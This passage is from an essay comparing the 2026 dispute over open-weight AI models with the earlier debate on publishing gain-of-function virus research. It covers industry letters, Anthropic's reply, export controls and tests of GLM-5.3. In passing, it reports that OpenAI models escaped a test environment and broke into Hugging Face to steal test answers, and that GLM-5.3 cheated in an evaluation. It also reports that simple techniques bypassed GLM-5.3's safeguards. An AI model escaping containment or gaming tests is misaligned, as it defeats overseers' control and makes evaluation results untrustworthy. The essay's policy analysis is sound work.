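The argument returned on a much larger scale in 2026. In June, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) warned that new AI rules might ban open models, perhaps by accident. A month later the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials were reviving efforts to restrict such models. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarizing *New York Times* reporting.

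On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organizations answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nearly all of them are companies, with a few nonprofits, such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, and no universities. Ai2 is not on the list, although it published its own case for open science the day the letter came out.

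Most of the letter makes economic arguments, which are good reasons to want open models but have little to do with freedom of inquiry. The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small businesses use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying top prices for every task. More organizations can then compete in making models and in selling chips and applications. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

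The signatories also argue on safety grounds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models that might go unnoticed in closed ones. They compare this with open-source software, whose users have long found and repaired its flaws. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and see what it does, whereas even specialists struggle to interpret billions of model weights. Outsiders can still test an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one.

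An incident that month supported their argument about defense. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that closed models refused to analyze the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it ran itself. Having the weights was an advantage here, although closed developers could reduce that advantage by placing fewer restrictions on trusted defenders.

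The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still think prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared data for researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" seems to imply that some restrictions might be justified later, but the signatories do not explain what would justify them.

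Nowhere do they claim a right to do research or to publish it. Like Scientists for Science, they defend openness by its results.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website on July 27. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

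He did think that capable open models could be more dangerous than closed ones, whoever makes them. Safeguards are hard to apply to open models, nobody can monitor how people use them, and their developers cannot withdraw them. The developer of a closed model can check requests on its own computers and block dangerous ones, but people who run a model themselves can leave out those checks. If the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, they can train it further until it stops refusing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users can often remove safeguards easily.

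Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while a defense could take years to deploy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) traced the wider dispute to two fears. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worry that a few gatekeepers will control powerful AI, whereas Amodei worries that it will spread faster than anyone can contain it, and both fears could be justified.

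Amodei proposed tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against companies that train on the outputs of others' models on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, including those from universities, so most of the research that Ai2 describes could probably continue. But if a closed model fails the tests, its developer can add monitoring and try again, while the developer of an open model may have no comparable remedy. Amodei does mention promising research on making open models safer.

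He also admits that testing would have to be global to work. Hedlin reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, an American company that keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards might give the world about half a year before people can download something similar. That time could help defenders, but American restrictions alone would not give them much more. Hedlin concludes that the US should develop safer open models of its own.

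### Commercial interests

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when more people use more models. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that protecting them had never been his goal.

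Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unconvinced and argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He has a point about Chinese models, which would be worse under limits on chips and on learning from other companies' models. But Amodei supports those limits mainly to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the US in AI, and that reason would apply even if Chinese companies kept every model closed.

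Commercial interest does not fully explain support for the letter, since Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models and both signed within days. Signing required little of them, however, because the letter does not commit anyone to releasing a model.

The administration backed away from the harshest options. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's new framework for reviewing advanced models explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that, as of mid-October, the US had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers of open models.

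### A call to prepare for slowing down

The nearest equivalent to the Cambridge Working Group's statement is "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published on July 28. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 names by August 2. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic.

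The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Cambridge group, by contrast, had asked for immediate limits. Flu researchers had managed a voluntary pause, whereas the AI employees thought competition made it too hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

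Their statement concerns the speed of AI development and does not mention publication or open weights. A company can therefore support both July documents without contradicting itself, and OpenAI did. The two aims may conflict in practice, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down will be much harder to enforce if anyone can download a model good enough to automate AI research.

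## Where the two defenses match and where they differ

AI researchers have looked to the virus dispute for guidance since at least 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) cited the debate about publishing gain-of-function research as a model of "healthy and necessary" discussion. That praise was generous to the virologists, since redacting the H5N1 papers was no longer practical by the time the advisory board took its final vote on them. The report, whose 26 authors included Dario Amodei, also suggested what are now called closed models as one way to limit misuse.

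Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used Fouchier's case to ask who should decide what language researchers may publish. Their own example was a program that predicted prison terms from Chinese court records. They doubted that a professional association should be the ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to be one.

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, makes a blunter comparison in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He assumes that gain-of-function research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which scientists still dispute, and describes the break-in at Hugging Face as AI's version of a "lab leak". He opposes a ban on AI development but wants companies to report dangerous incidents. He compares the experiments themselves, whereas the researchers compared decisions about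 what to publish.

The table pairs the main arguments of Scientists for Science with their nearest equivalents in AI.

| Scientists for Science | Counterpart in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on pathogens is essential for fighting disease | Scientists need open models to understand AI | Largely, though less powerful models are often enough |
| Safe laboratories protect people better than limits on experiments | Safeguards protect people better than limits on release | Poorly, because users can remove an open model's safeguards |
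| Benefits are hard to foresee, so risk-benefit analysis is difficult | AI risk forecasting is unscientific | Yes, with the same weakness: harms are hard to foresee too |
| Regulation is already extensive | Developers test their own models | No |
| Outside experts should assess specific experiments | Outside experts should test specific models | Yes, if they do it before release |

### Papers, viruses and weights

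Repeating a virus experiment from a paper takes a laboratory, materials and years of training, whereas anyone with a powerful enough computer can run downloaded model weights. In that respect, weights are more like a virus sample than a paper, and Scientists for Science never claimed a right to send samples to anyone who asked.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who could use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. These people gain the most from publication. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who were already close to finding it, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Releasing the weights along with the paper therefore lets many more people use the results, for good or harm.

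Scientists want access to model weights because few academics can afford to train a large model again, whereas a virologist can check another's paper by repeating the experiment. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges that some safety research, including some of its own, needs weights.

The weights are closer to a finished product for some attacks than for others. A model can break into a computer by itself, but someone who gets advice about pathogens from a model must still do the laboratory work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that four leading AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models' biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. Such a model can help a reader do more with a virology paper, so capable models may also increase the marginal risk of publishing the virus research.

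### Whether openness favors defenders

People who publish something dangerous often argue that it helps others prepare. Those in AI borrowed this argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, critics said that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the model. Two master's students at Brown University replicated it to show that this was easy. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and found minimal evidence of misuse, according to Leins and colleagues.

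According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the argument's strength depends on whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can apply it. It also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. The argument is much stronger for software than for biological viruses, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically, while some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

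Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can exploit human habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so some of those publications might still be worthwhile. They also dealt mainly with deliberate misuse, whereas the Cambridge group was more worried about accidents.

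Shevlane and Dafoe's framework exposes a problem with marginal risk. A developer can argue that a release adds little danger because a competitor will soon release something similar, and every competitor can use the same excuse. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who reached similar results at about the same time, could both have called their own papers harmless on these grounds. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for future releases, but any later decision has to take into account the models people can already download.

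### Evidence from GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200, according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*.

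Vonk also tabulates Anthropic's results on building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4, Mythos Preview completed 6, and the earlier open model GLM-5.2 completed none. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for marginal risk, because attackers could already download that model. GLM-5.3 therefore gives people without access to the best closed models a new, though limited, ability.

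Anthropic sells closed models, so independent tests are especially valuable here. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored zero on Anthropic's second test. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI then found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it also completed multistage attacks in tests by the firm Irregular. But it cheated in a separate evaluation, so there is reason to trust working attacks more than test scores.

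Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report the most worrying demonstration, from the research group Epoch AI. The AI model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could read the files of anyone who visited it. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian summary, adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

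This weakens the best argument for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe thought software favored defenders because fixes are quick to make and spread, but here the attacker learned where to look from the published fix. Defenders could still respond. Mozilla closed the hole on October 27 after Epoch AI warned it, and software makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

A successful test does not show that the public was harmed. Nathan Lambert, who had earlier warned against banning open models, argued in the autumn that little had changed in the month after the release, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open in April. A wave of serious software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he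 was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He pointed out that an attacker who finds an exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

It is hard to tell how much open weights contributed to that wave. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a rise in the number they disclose could be good news. The tests show that GLM-5.3 gave attackers a new ability at low cost, but not how much extra damage attackers have done with it.

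### Estimating deaths from open models

Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, because nobody can send a vaccine to every person overnight. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had that ability.

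The estimate starts from COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people, and an added chance of such a pandemic of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Those figures give a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a yearly chance of about 0.33%, or some allowance for much deadlier pandemics, which the author mentions. Even 0.1% is at the top of the range Gryphon estimated for accidents in all US gain-of-function research. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of competent bioterrorists, which nobody knows.

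The author still thought the benefits of releasing such models were probably larger. Open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and both might reduce the chance of an AI takeover. The author put expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the expected toll by one part in 16,000.

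The conclusion therefore depends on whether a very small effect is positive or negative. The author conceded that open weights might also speed up dangerous AI development. A commenter objected that safety researchers mostly used small models and had barely touched the largest open ones. If so, releasing the largest models would bring much less benefit. Better access to closed models would also reduce the benefit. The author was not willing to campaign for open-weight releases, and expected them to become harmful once models could greatly accelerate AI research.

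### Review before release

Virologists in 2014 could point to containment rules and committees that reviewed their plans before an experiment began, but weight releases have no equivalent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of testing with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai chose its own reviewers and made the final decision. By the time CAISI published its assessment on September 17, anyone could download the model.

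The timing of review matters more for model weights than for most experiments, because a reviewer who finds a dangerous ability after the weights are released can only warn people, whereas a committee can stop a virus study partway through if it notices a problem.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for government review before release. It rejects the argument that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them, since people can sometimes defeat the safeguards on closed models too. But a review has little force unless the government can ban a model that fails, and many people think a ban is unenforceable once copies have spread.

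Governments also have less financial influence over AI companies than over virologists. A university laboratory that loses its federal grant may have to stop work, whereas the companies that train the largest models mostly use their own money. To restrict these companies, a government usually has to regulate them directly, which raises harder legal questions than withholding a grant.

### Export controls and free speech

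Leins and colleagues wrote in 2020 that export controls did not govern algorithms. They overlooked earlier US controls on encryption software, and their claim is now out of date. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide.

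Lawfare called the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day for anyone to download. The order blocked access to two models that their developer could already monitor and withdraw, but it could not block access to an open one. Its legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review explained that nobody has settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

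An earlier rule, from January 2025, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the government announced that May that it would rescind it. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any weights a developer had published. The European rules in Fouchier's case similarly exempted information in the public domain. Exempting a paper that has already been widely read makes sense, but exempting published weights lets a developer avoid the control by publishing them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious example because they can't be downloaded.

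The US Constitution may also limit what the government can do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

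Weights seem closer to the DVD program. Researchers do study them, but most people download them to run a model rather than to learn from them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. A paper describing a model has a much stronger claim to protection, so a government might be able to restrict the weights without restricting publication of the science.

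### Concentration of power

Virologists rarely argued that many laboratories should hold dangerous viruses to keep any one laboratory from becoming too powerful. Having fewer laboratories generally means fewer chances of an accident, and being the only laboratory with a virus that spreads between ferrets gives it little control over anyone else.

AI is different because a few companies may come to control a technology that everyone depends on. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said that preventing this is the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). In 2018, Brundage and colleagues similarly warned that companies might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that protected their competitive position.

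This argument can justify accepting some marginal risk, but how much depends on the kind of power involved. If the concern is that hospitals and small businesses will depend on one supplier, a decent open model without dangerous abilities would help a great deal. If the concern is that a company or government could use AI to seize control, people might need open models nearly as strong as the best closed ones, and such models are also the most dangerous to release. Even then, open weights might not be enough, because whoever owns the most computing power can run more copies of the same model.

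### Restricting pathogen data

The two disputes overlap in a proposal that Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026. They wanted to restrict the pathogen data most likely to give dangerous abilities to biological AI models, which learn from genetic sequences and experimental results instead of ordinary text. They proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modeled on biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open at level 0. Controls would become stricter at each level, and the strictest would cover data, including results from gain-of-function experiments, on changes that make human viruses more dangerous, such as by making them more transmissible.

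Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. However, other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on human viruses. The LessWrong post predicts the same problem with language models, and its guess is that filtering out virology data might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Restricting the data itself would make this retraining harder, but only for results that are not already public.

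The controls would hinder some open science. Researchers who design vaccines or watch for dangerous new strains need some of the same data, and an approval process could delay them during an outbreak. It could also favor well-known institutions over scientists in poorer countries. The levels would need careful definitions, or they could repeat the trouble over the tuberculosis projects.

The proposal would let approved scientists use the data, but the US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for many of the experiments that would produce it. Data controls would therefore matter most for privately funded and foreign laboratories, which do not depend on American grants.
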